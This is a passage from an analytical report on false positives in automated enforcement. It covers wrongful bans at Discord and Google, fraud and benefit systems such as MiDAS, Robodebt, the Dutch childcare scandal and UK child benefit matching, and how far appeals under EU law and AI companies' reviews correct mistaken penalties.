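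This is an unusually pure case of lock-in, because the human reviewers reached the right decision but it had no effect on the penalty. A company that tracked only completed reviews and correct decisions would not have noticed the problem for two months.

Without the software fault, the classifier error would have been minor, because the affected users would only have been unable to upload files until the review ended. A more accurate matching system would have flagged fewer users by mistake, but those it did flag would still have been banned. Discord could have found the fault by regularly counting the accounts that staff had cleared but the system still listed as banned, a number that should always be close to zero.

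Discord's support team counted about 8,200 wrongful bans from May onwards, plus 200 over one weekend in July. Its co-founder Stanislav Vishnevskiy gave the first figure as about 8,000. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* compares this with more than 200 million monthly users, which works out at roughly one user in 24,000. Errors this rare would hardly show in overall statistics. The bans finally attracted attention after the July weekend, because the 200 people who lost their accounts had all been banned over the same odd kind of picture and could recognise a pattern, unlike the thousands banned earlier over a mixture of other harmless images.

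Discord says that staff always review flagged content before the company takes any action, but also that the system pauses uploads during the review. This is a small contradiction, because the pause is itself a penalty. It is mild and easy to defend when the suspected material is child abuse, but it is still a policy choice, and even a system without bugs would impose it on harmless users.

### Google: locked out by a security system

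On 28 November 2026, a developer named Noah posted a screenshot of a disabled Google account, and millions of people saw it. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that when Noah tried to use Antigravity, Google's AI coding app, it asked for an identity check, and the account was disabled while he was trying to complete it. Many developers concluded that they could lose their email and photos by using Google's AI products.

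Google restored the account within a day and called the suspension "a mistake on our part". It said an automated system that looks for hijacked or abusive accounts had caused it, and that AI use had nothing to do with it. According to *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026), Noah's own explanation was that he had started a trial on an account after a long period of inactivity. This is a typical classifier error. A thief who takes over a forgotten account also starts using paid services after a long gap, so the behaviour is suspicious, even though most people who return to an old account are probably its owners.

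Locking the whole account was a policy choice. Google compares its system to a bank that watches for fraudulent access, but a locked Google account usually cuts off much more than a blocked bank card does. The account holds someone's email, documents and pictures, and often the means to reset their other passwords. Locking everything protects the owner if the account has been hijacked, but a mistaken lock shuts the owner out of all of it. Google did limit the damage by delaying deletion. Its notice gave October 2027 as the earliest date on which it would consider deleting the account, so Noah had almost 11 months to get the decision reversed before he could lose any data.

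A second complaint concerned the links between services. Ed Andersen, another developer, wrote that Google froze his payments account after he tried to pay for fried chicken with his phone. The freeze stopped his advertising income and suspended his YouTube channel from the programme that pays creators, though he did not report losing his whole Google account. Google has not published an explanation, so nobody outside the company knows whether the freeze was a mistake. Even a justified freeze on payments could spread to YouTube in this way if one service relies on another.

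The table separates the causes as far as the public evidence allows.

| Case | Classifier error | Software fault | Policy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: child-exploitation bans | Likely in some cases, but mostly unexplained | None reported | One violation can end an account; linked accounts may go too |
| Meta: late 2025 | Unknown | A bug more than doubled false positives | None reported |
| Discord | Harmless images matched harmful ones | Bans replaced upload pauses and outlasted the review | Uploads stop before a person has looked |
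| Google: Noah | An owner looked like a hijacker or bot | None reported | Suspicion locks the whole account |
| Google: Andersen | Unknown | None reported | A payments freeze affects other services |

Google responded to the controversy over Noah's account mainly by changing a policy that had not caused his lockout. Sharma (2026) reports in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* that, under Antigravity's new terms, a violation can lead only to suspension from Antigravity, which users can appeal, with "no impact on your broader Google account". This is an improvement for people who break the app's rules, since the old terms left the scope of a penalty unclear. But Noah had not broken those rules, and the security system that locked him out can still disable an entire account on suspicion. Google has promised to reduce that system's false positives and to use text-message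 checks more widely so that more owners can unlock their accounts themselves.

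## Evidence from fraud detection in payments and public benefits

Banks and welfare agencies both search very large numbers of payments for fraud. A bank that wrongly declines a card payment can often correct the mistake within minutes, but a welfare agency that wrongly records a fraud may take money from someone's wages for years. Only two of the five systems described here used a trained classifier: a Spanish bank's card screening and a Dutch model for childcare benefits. The other three, in Michigan, Australia and the UK, used fixed rules or matched one database against another, so their failures are evidence about enforcement but not about the accuracy of classifiers.

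### Declined card payments

Banks screen card payments with fixed rules and a classifier's risk score. They can block a suspicious payment, pass it to investigators, or ask the cardholder to confirm it. In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) tested whether a better classifier could reduce false alarms at the Spanish bank BBVA.

BBVA gave the researchers about 900 million payments from three years, along with its fraud reports. The bank's existing system judged each payment only by its own details. The new classifier also used the card's history, such as its average payment and the number of different shops where it had been used. The researchers trained it on about 2.7 million payments, used another 326,000 to choose a threshold that caught at least 89% of frauds, and tested it on 1.85 million more.

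| | Existing system | New classifier | New classifier, weighted by amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest payments flagged | 289,124 | 53,592 | 133,254 |
| Precision | 12% | 41% | 22% |
| Bank's loss from false positives | €319,000 | €39,000 | €184,000 |
| Bank's loss from missed fraud | €125,000 | €639,000 | €72,000 |
| Total loss | €445,000 | €678,000 | €255,000 |

At first, the new classifier cut false positives by more than 80% but would have lost the bank more money, because it missed larger frauds. The researchers then multiplied each score by the payment amount before applying a threshold. This version caught more of the expensive frauds and still flagged 54% fewer honest payments than the existing system. But it flagged about 80,000 more honest payments than the unweighted version, because the researchers had chosen the threshold to protect the bank's money.

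Their estimate leaves out the customer's losses. It assumes that half of all wrongly declined sales go through on a second try and that the bank loses its 1.75% fee on the rest. A wrongful decline therefore costs the bank 0.875% of the payment, while a missed fraud costs it the whole amount. With these figures, the cost-based threshold described earlier is only about 0.9%. The bank would gain by declining up to 114 honest payments to stop one fraudulent payment of the same size. Customers would probably set the threshold higher, because a wrongful decline can leave them unable to pay for something they need immediately, such as a hotel room at midnight.

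The test also overstated how common fraud is. It used only cards with at least one known fraud, so about 2.3% of its payments were fraudulent, compared with about 0.014% of all 900 million. At that lower base rate, the same error rates would reduce the new classifier's precision from 41% to about 0.4%. Cards with no history of fraud may well produce fewer false alarms, so the 0.4% figure isn't an estimate of precision in live use. The comparison between the systems is more reliable than any of the three precision figures.

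Wedge and colleagues also cite a 2015 industry report estimating that wrongly blocked sales totaled $118 billion, against $9 billion of real card fraud. These sums are not comparable losses, since a customer whose card is declined may pay with another. The same report found that 32% of shoppers stopped buying from a merchant after a decline, which is a more direct sign of harm.

A wrongly declined payment is fairly easy to repair because the customer finds out at once and can supply the missing evidence. The bank can text the customer to ask whether the payment is genuine, and the customer can reply before leaving the shop. The penalty applies only to that payment.

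Freezing or closing an account is far more serious than declining a payment. The customer may be unable to withdraw their wages, and rent and loan payments may fail. Confirming one payment no longer helps, because the bank now suspects the customer. In the UK, a bank that suspects money laundering may break the law by telling the customer about its suspicion, so the customer can't respond to it. A 0.9% threshold that may be tolerable for declining a payment the customer can confirm by text would be indefensible for freezing an account.

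### Michigan: from an unanswered form to seized wages

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using an automated system called MiDAS. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling in a lawsuit by five claimants, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system made its fraud findings with "logic trees", fixed chains of rules that the agency had supplied.

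A case began when MiDAS found a discrepancy between the wages an employer reported and the earnings a claimant reported. Some discrepancies arose only from how MiDAS calculated income. Employers reported wages quarterly, while claimants reported earnings weekly. According to the complaint summarised in an earlier ruling by the same court, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2018), MiDAS spread the quarter's income evenly over its weeks, even if the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. Suppose someone earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other nine. The formula assigns them $400 for each of the 13 weeks, so they seem to have hidden $3,600.

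MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, due within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. The form didn't explain the suspicion or warn that silence would lead to a finding of fraud. If no answer arrived in time, the system issued a finding that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency, although it had no way of assessing intent. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant denied any intent.

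At this step, MiDAS recorded an uncertain inference as fact. Mismatched wage records are some evidence of an overpayment, but an unanswered form is very weak evidence that a claimant lied. Some claimants had moved house, and others no longer checked their online accounts because they had stopped claiming benefits. MiDAS usually made its findings at night, and in some cases it moved a file from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds.

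The finding of intent also added a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. MiDAS recorded that Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, had earned exactly $733.45 and been overpaid $362 in each of 13 weeks. Cole therefore owed $4,706 in benefits and $18,824 in penalties. The identical weekly figures support Cole's argument that they came from income spreading, although Cole later admitted fraud in a court-approved agreement with the agency.

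Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment. If the claimant didn't pay, MiDAS had the state and federal tax authorities divert the claimant's tax refunds. If the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from the claimant's wages.

Even a prompt appeal didn't always prevent a seizure. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes one example, based on allegations the court had to accept as true at that stage. In December 2014, the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910 for fraud. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. It finally read the information he had sent and declared its findings void on 30 September 2015. He had already sued by the time it returned the money.

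Two official reviews measured how often the fraud findings were wrong.

| Findings reviewed | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review, 2017: decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review, 2017: referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Final review, 2017: all cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The first review covered only some of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged by then, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). It found that 20,965 of 22,427 findings were wrong, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The final review covered everyone with a fraud penalty who had not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 findings, and the state had already dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR (2017). Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies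 the first review's 93% error rate to all 60,000-plus findings, but the final review supports a figure of 70%.

In the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the agency said that most people whose fraud findings were reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The wage comparison therefore often found a real overpayment, and the system's main error was treating it as deliberate. Someone who mistakenly received $1,000 too much should have repaid $1,000, but with the full penalty they owed $5,000.

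Involving a person helped less than might be expected. Investigators' cases still had a reversal rate of 44%, and that rate may have been lower partly because of which cases they received. Staff could make fraud findings using the same logic trees as the computer. A person required to treat silence as proof of intent will repeat the system's mistake even after reading the file carefully. The agency's consultants had proposed that examiners review the system's recommendations, but an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval.

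The state also had a financial reason to tolerate false positives. Michigan Public reports that the fund that received fraud penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that legislators used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget. In the agency's accounts, a wrongful penalty was income until someone successfully challenged it, whereas a cost-based threshold assumes that it counts as a loss.

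The agency stopped automated fraud findings in August 2015, after almost two years, and took another two years to complete its review. It then said it was refunding $20.8 million. A separate $20 million settlement followed in October 2022, seven years after Bauserman sued. An earlier court decision had limited the lawsuit to people who first had money taken on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022), which excluded many of the earliest victims. Kohl, who has represented claimants, writes that the agency still treats findings as final if nobody appealed within 30 days, even if the claimant never received the notice, and that some people were still losing wages.

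### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration, which pays childcare benefits, used a trained risk classification model to score applications for the likelihood of errors. Officials checked those with the highest scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the country's data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

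This was a serious fault in the classifier, because it could direct checks towards foreign parents who had done nothing wrong. But a high score only led to a check by an official, and a separate all-or-nothing rule determined the size of any penalty. Parents had to pay part of their childcare bill themselves. If they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the administration could demand back the whole year's benefit.

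Suppose a family has a childcare bill of €12,000 and receives €10,000 in benefits, but can prove only €1,500 of its own €2,000 share. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the family would owe €10,000, which is 20 times the €500 it would owe if the rule reclaimed only the unproven amount.

A more accurate classifier would not have solved this problem, because correct flags can do more damage than false positives when the rule is disproportionate. For example, a classifier might flag 1,000 such families, of whom 200 have a €500 shortfall and 800 have paid in full. If 80 of those 800 have lost their receipts, the administration reclaims €800,000 from them and €2 million from the 200 with shortfalls. A perfect classifier would spare the 80 families, but the 200 would still lose €2 million over shortfalls totalling €100,000. If it also found families that the old model had missed, the total harm could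 rise.

Suspicion didn't always start with the model. In 2014, officials who suspected a childcare agency of fraud stopped payments to more than 200 families who used it. They didn't need a score for each family to do this. The algorithm therefore doesn't explain the whole scandal, and the number of families harmed doesn't measure the classifier's error rate.

Parents had to produce contracts, invoices and bank statements from earlier years. Officials treated missing proof of payment as proof that the family had no right to any of the benefit, which turned an uncertain inference into a recorded fact. They could also record that a debt resulted from intent or gross negligence, which barred the parent from an affordable payment plan. The national ombudsman criticised how the families were treated in 2017, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October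 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and compensation took years longer.

### Robodebt: averaging on a larger scale

Australia's Robodebt scheme made much the same calculation error as Michigan, and it too used a fixed rule instead of a classifier. The Department of Human Services used the scheme to recover welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry, the scheme relied heavily on income averaging.

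Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax records often covered a longer period. Suppose a student earns A$10,400 in a summer job, then claims benefits for 20 fortnights while studying and earning nothing. Averaged over the 26 fortnights in a year, the income is A$400 a fortnight, so the student appears to have concealed A$8,000 during the 20 fortnights on benefits. The inquiry's expert on social security, writing for Austaxpolicy, notes that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

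The department had used averaging before Robodebt, but its staff decided whether a debt existed only after examining the file, speaking to the recipient and asking employers for information. According to passages from the inquiry's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, Robodebt allowed the department to raise a debt from tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed. A recipient who didn't supply details to contradict the figure faced the debt and potentially an automatic 10% penalty.

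Recipients often needed payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the power to demand these documents itself. Recipients had to find them despite having less access. Someone whose former employer had closed might have no way to get them, even if every fortnightly report had been correct.

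*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

The scheme drew heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government did not stop raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that a class action settlement followed in 2020, along with a decision to reduce to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. Some recipients may have been overpaid, since averaging works well for people with steady earnings, but the department could not reliably identify them from averages alone.

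The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency generally not start or continue recovering a debt while the person disputes it. That rule would have protected Bauserman's tax refund in Michigan. It would have done less for people who never received a notice, because they couldn't dispute a debt they didn't know about.

### UK child benefit and the missing return journeys

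HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose their entitlement, but HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so a wrong payment can continue for years. To find such cases, HMRC had the Home Office match its claimant list against airline passenger data. The system flagged anyone who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks, using a fixed cut-off rather than a trained classifier.

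*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes a 2024 trial that went well. Experienced staff first checked payroll records and excluded people with evidence of continuing work in the UK. HMRC then suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and found 61% of them ineligible.

Before the full launch in August 2025, HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process because the experienced staff it had planned to use weren't available in time and it considered the check too complicated for temporary workers. The travel data also covered the past five years instead of 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the launch. By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

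The travel data had known gaps. Airlines collected the details before departure, so a parent who cancelled a trip could appear to have left and never returned. The data covered only flights, so a family who flew out and came back by ferry could also seem to be abroad. This gap particularly affected people in Northern Ireland, because many return through Ireland and cross the land border. About 800 of the suspended claimants lived in Northern Ireland, and The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes how reports of errors came first from there and then from across Britain.

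The National Audit Office compared the two stages by including the cases that payroll checks removed.

| | Trial | Full launch |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Found ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Found eligible or cleared by payroll records | 46% | 59% |
| Still open in April 2026 | 0% | 3% |

In late October, HMRC brought back a simplified payroll check, which cleared 5,327 claimants. If HMRC had run this check before suspending payments, it would have prevented more than a third of the wrongful suspensions using data it already had, and the share of suspended claimants who were ineligible would have risen from 38% to about 49%.

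Both the 38% and the 59% are uncertain. HMRC ended payments to people who didn't reply, so it may have counted some eligible families as ineligible. It also began letting claimants confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so some of those it cleared may have moved abroad.

Before the launch, HMRC estimated that the scheme would affect less than 1% of recipients and that eligible families would face only a small administrative burden. The first estimate was correct, since the scheme affected 23,794 of 6.9 million recipients, or about 0.3%. But most of those affected were eligible, and proving it was hard. Those who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page form with 73 questions. HMRC also asked for evidence such as return tickets, which someone who had cancelled a trip could not supply.

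HMRC says that staff, not an automated system, suspended the payments and judged the evidence. However, staff suspended payments before asking the family, when the travel match was the main evidence. HMRC recorded its inference as a suspension, which was at least provisional, whereas Michigan recorded intentional fraud.

HMRC noticed the problem through phone calls. It handled 132 calls from affected claimants in the week beginning 15 September and 3,205 in the week beginning 27 October. Complaints about child benefit as a whole did not rise, so an agency that watched only formal complaints would have missed the problem. Press reports and members of parliament added pressure.

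HMRC began to correct the process within two to four weeks of the problems emerging. By mid-November, it had completed 76% of the cases it eventually confirmed as eligible, and by the end of December, 93%. The correction was much faster than in the other benefit cases, but HMRC couldn't calculate the average time families had waited for their money. At the 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives about £45 a week, so an eight-week suspension would withhold about £360. HMRC later paid the arrears, but by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people.

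The intervention still saved an estimated £60 million, and some of the claims it stopped might otherwise have continued for years. The travel data were useful for deciding whom to question. When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to reply before suspending payments.

### How the five systems compare

The correction times below run from the first wrongful penalties or widespread criticism to the main correction. Individual repayments often took longer.

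| System | Basis for suspicion | When the inference became a recorded fact | What the person had to prove | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Trained classifier plus fixed rules | When the bank declined the payment | That they had made the payment | Often minutes |
| Michigan: MiDAS | Fixed rules | When silence or certain answers became intentional fraud | That they had not misled the agency | Almost four years to complete the review |
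| Netherlands: childcare benefits | Trained classifier in some cases, suspicion of childcare agencies in others | When missing proof cancelled the whole benefit | That they had paid their full share | At least five years for families affected in 2014 |
| Australia: Robodebt | Data matching and averaging | When an unconfirmed average became a debt | What they had earned in each fortnight, sometimes years earlier | More than three years after heavy criticism |
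| UK: child benefit | Data matching | When a travel match led to a suspension | That they still lived in the UK | About two to four months for most eligible families |

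## Appeals and what they can repair

Appeals correct only the mistakes that somebody contests in time. Michigan's claimants could appeal from the start, but the state later had to reverse about 44,000 fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

### An appeal as a second classifier

An appeal is a second attempt to classify the same case. The reviewer can wrongly uphold a penalty against a harmless user or wrongly lift one from an offender. Unlike the first classifier, the reviewer sees only the cases that users bring. For a wrongful penalty,

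chance of reversal = chance that the user appeals × chance that the service hears the appeal × chance that the reviewer sees the error

If these chances are 30%, 80% and 60%, appeals reverse 14.4% of wrongful penalties and leave about 86% in place. The table applies the same rates to the earlier example of a million sessions. It assumes that offenders appeal and get a hearing as often as harmless users, and that the reviewer wrongly clears 10% of offenders.

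| | Harmless users | Offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Penalized | 500 | 90 |
| Appeal | 150 | 27 |
| Get a hearing | 120 | about 22 |
| Win | 72 | about 2 |
| Still penalized | 428 | about 88 |

Appeals raise precision, the share of penalized people who were correctly flagged, only from 15% to 17%, even though more than half of the appeals that get a hearing succeed.

A reviewer who never made a mistake would raise the chance of reversing a wrongful penalty from 14.4% to 24%. Getting every wrongly penalized user to appeal would raise it to 48%, even with the reviewer's current error rate.

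If few appeals succeed, the right to appeal justifies only a slightly lower threshold for closing an account. In the earlier calculation, a 50% chance of winning an appeal lowered the threshold from 75% to 67%, but a 14.4% chance lowers it only to 73%. Appeals may repair a larger share of the harm if people with more to lose are more likely to appeal, but some of those people can't appeal because they don't know why they were penalized or don't speak the language of the form.

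### Rights to a review in EU law

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users at least six months after a decision to complain, free of charge, about removed posts, reduced visibility or suspended accounts. If a complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, and the platform can't rely on automated systems alone. The smallest companies are exempt.

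Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified independent body. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, explains that platforms have to engage with these bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions. The platform pays for the procedure, and the user pays at most a small fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the user can still go to court.

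Article 23 requires a platform to warn and then suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. The platform must also stop processing complaints, for a reasonable period, from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones. In both cases it must consider the individual circumstances, including how serious the misuse is.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can contest the decision, give their side and demand that a human intervene. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on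 it. The same reasoning could apply to a classifier's score that a moderator almost always follows.

It is less clear how these rights apply to AI services. A freelancer who loses an account full of client work could argue that the effect is significant, but someone who gets one answer from a weaker model probably couldn't. Articles 20, 21 and 23 cover platforms that publish users' posts, which fits a social network better than a private chat. OpenAI says in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August, which brings stricter duties by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). The designation doesn't settle whether someone banned over a private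 conversation can take the case to an outside body.

### What the EU's reversal figures measure

In the DSA's first two years, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems. Platforms reversed about 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Most decisions never lead to a complaint, so the share of all decisions that are wrong may not be 30%. The table compares two hypothetical platforms whose reviewers make no mistakes.

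| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 300 | 3,000 |
| Complaints against wrong decisions | 150 | 150 |
| Complaints against correct decisions | 350 | 350 |
| Share of complaints that succeed | 30% | 30% |

Platform B wrongly penalizes ten times as many users as platform A, but the appeal success rate is the same because only one in 20 of those users appeals, compared with half on platform A.

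Success rates also vary widely between services. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post that analyses the platforms' official reports, covers the second half of 2025. Platforms that disclosed outcomes reversed their decisions, wholly or partly, in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. The rate was 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN, 46.2% at TikTok and 9.6% at YouTube. A seller may win by supplying a missing document even if the original decision was reasonable, so the gap between SHEIN and YouTube doesn't show which company makes better first decisions.

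Very few disputes reach an independent body. Users submitted 14,989 in that half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Of the 7,770 disputes with a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. Many of these decisions probably had nothing to do with the content in dispute, so the figure is weaker evidence of platform error than it appears.

### Disputes without evidence

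Appeals Centre Europe is a certified dispute body that covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. It asks the platform for the disputed content and checks the decision against the platform's own rules. If the content doesn't arrive within 30 days, the centre can decide for the user by default. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* gives these figures for April 2025 to March 2026:

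| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Centre reviewed the content and overturned the platform's decision | 1,714 |
| Centre reviewed the content and upheld the platform's decision | 1,193 |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 |

The centre overturned 59% of the decisions it could review. Including default decisions would raise the figure to 88%, but that figure would mostly measure how often platforms failed to send material. The 85.5% in the blog post probably has the same problem. At User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, 66% of decisions on restricted content were based on information being missing in cases where the platform should have supplied the content.

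Even the 59% is a poor measure of wrongful penalties, because more than 2,100 of the 2,907 reviewed cases were about content a platform had left up. The centre overturned 52% of nearly 600 removals and 35% of fewer than 150 account suspensions.

Suspensions were the largest group of eligible disputes, but platforms rarely supplied the evidence for them. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases, or about 2%, so the 35% is a weak guide to the rest. If platforms mostly sent material in cases they were confident of winning, the true share of wrongful suspensions would be higher. According to the centre, platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, although the user had given all the agreed details. Sometimes they sent only the user's profile bio.

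A ban can be right even when the evidence for it is missing, because the platform may have deleted illegal material or acted on a pattern of behaviour that no single post shows. But nobody outside the company can then check the ban, and if the company really can't find the evidence, its own staff can only trust the earlier decision. Meta can produce evidence at least sometimes, since it gave the Oversight Board the posts behind the ban that the board upheld.

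The centre counts missing evidence against the platform, whereas Dutch officials counted lost receipts against parents. The centre's approach is fairer because the platform made the accusation and controls the records. However, a default decision against the platform doesn't restore the account, and it gives the platform no new argument for reversing the penalty.

Platforms can also ignore decisions that the centre makes on the merits. Eder and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights, report that TikTok's final handling of a case matched User Rights' recommendation almost 90% of the time, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Users got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and fewer than 7% of cases against Meta. The Commission's claim that such bodies restore content and accounts is therefore overstated.

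The formula needs a fourth factor, the chance that the service carries out the reversal. If a service carried out reversals only 13% of the time, the 14.4% in the earlier example would fall below 2%. This step failed at Discord, where some users stayed banned after staff had cleared them.

Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts, which include the most damaging wrongful bans described earlier. A Hungarian dispute body also rejected cases about accounts suspended after a hack because it couldn't identify a separate decision that the user could challenge.

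### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts and reversed 42,000 bans on appeal. Its earlier reports, from January 2026, August 2025 and February 2025, give much smaller totals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
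| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The percentages are approximate because some appeals concern bans from an earlier period. Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more harmless people, its reviewers may have become better at finding mistaken bans, or different kinds of users may have appealed. We can't tell from the totals which explanation is right.

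Reversed bans made up only about 0.4% of all bans in the first half of 2026, but this isn't the share of bans that were wrong, because no one appealed for about 96% of the banned accounts. Many of those accounts may have belonged to people who create accounts in bulk and just open another. Others may have belonged to harmless users who gave up.

An overturn rate can be low because few bans were wrong or because reviewers missed most of the wrong ones. Suppose that two services each receive 1,000 appeals. At the first, 40 of the bans are wrong, and reviewers find 80% of the mistakes. At the second, 400 are wrong, and reviewers find 8% of the mistakes. Both services reverse 32 bans and report an overturn rate of 3.2%. An independent check of 100 rejected appeals at each service would find about one wrongful ban at the first and 38 at the second.

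OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has totals for government data requests and child-safety reports but not for bans or appeals. OpenAI reports on complaints from EU users in separate data tables. It files warnings under a category of suspension, which complicates using those tables to count bans.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says that the company "may reassess" a penalty when a user appeals, and that it lifts the penalty if the appeal succeeds. The company's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 promised that a human agent would review appeals against closed accounts. Its *Our commitment to community safety* describes reviewing appeals "to confirm the outcome". This may just be loose wording, but a reviewer who sets out to confirm a decision is less likely to find a mistake in it.

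If an appeal decision is final, a user who appeals before a system fault is fixed may stay banned afterwards. After a system failure in mid-2026, OpenAI admitted that an issue had caused some accounts to be "incorrectly suspended" and restored access. *Banned for no reason, terrible support* (Madbaron, 2026), a forum post, describes the user appealing immediately and losing before OpenAI had fixed the fault. Madbaron believed that people who had waited got their accounts back automatically. OpenAI's support staff replied that Madbaron's account had been banned a day before the mass error and that a specialised team had manually reviewed the case, so the ban may have been unrelated to the fault.

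However, the same staff confirmed that support cannot override a final appeal decision or start a second review. This rule is a problem when evidence that would clear a user emerges after the decision. It can then unfairly leave users who appeal promptly worse off than those who wait.

### When the reviewer repeats the first mistake

Companies can review appeals cheaply with another AI model, but the two models may make the same mistake. Suppose a reviewing model would normally catch 90% of the classifier's errors. If 60% of those errors are caused by something that also misleads the reviewer, such as a harmless word that both models associate with weapons, the reviewer catches only 36% of the errors. With the same appeal and hearing rates as before, the chance of reversal falls from about 22% to 9%.

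Ordinary accuracy tests would hardly reveal this weakness. A reviewer that repeated every mistake of the classifier in the earlier example would still be right about 99.95% of randomly chosen harmless sessions, but it would uphold every wrongful penalty. An operator therefore has to test an appeals reviewer on cases the classifier got wrong.

Having a model from another company review the appeal may help, although it could have learned from much of the same text. New information, such as a user's explanation or a login record from an unfamiliar country, is probably more useful because it can change the decision even if the reviewer reads the original message exactly as the classifier did. But users can provide it only if they know what they are accused of. In a forum thread called *Account Deactivated*, rvarella asks how to prove innocence without understanding the charge. OpenAI reviewed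 the account again, kept the ban and declined to give further details.

Human reviewers can also repeat a machine's mistakes by deferring to it. If a reviewer would catch 80% of errors on their own but accepts the machine's label in half of all cases, they will catch only 40%. A service could measure deference by hiding the machine's score from some reviewers and comparing how often the two groups reverse penalties.

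Reviewers are more likely to defer to the classifier when their workload is heavy. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 46 people working eight-hour days, which a large AI company can afford. The 165 million complaints in the EU came to about 226,000 a day, and reviewing those at the same pace would take about 4,700 people working every day of the year. Many large companies would share that cost, but it explains why platforms want software to do most of the reviewing.

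Repeated appeals don't necessarily correct a wrongful penalty. If each review independently misses 40% of errors, a harmless user has about a 1% chance of losing five appeals in a row. If the same misunderstanding affects all five reviews, the chance is closer to 40%. A user who keeps losing may also start to look like someone who abuses the complaint system.

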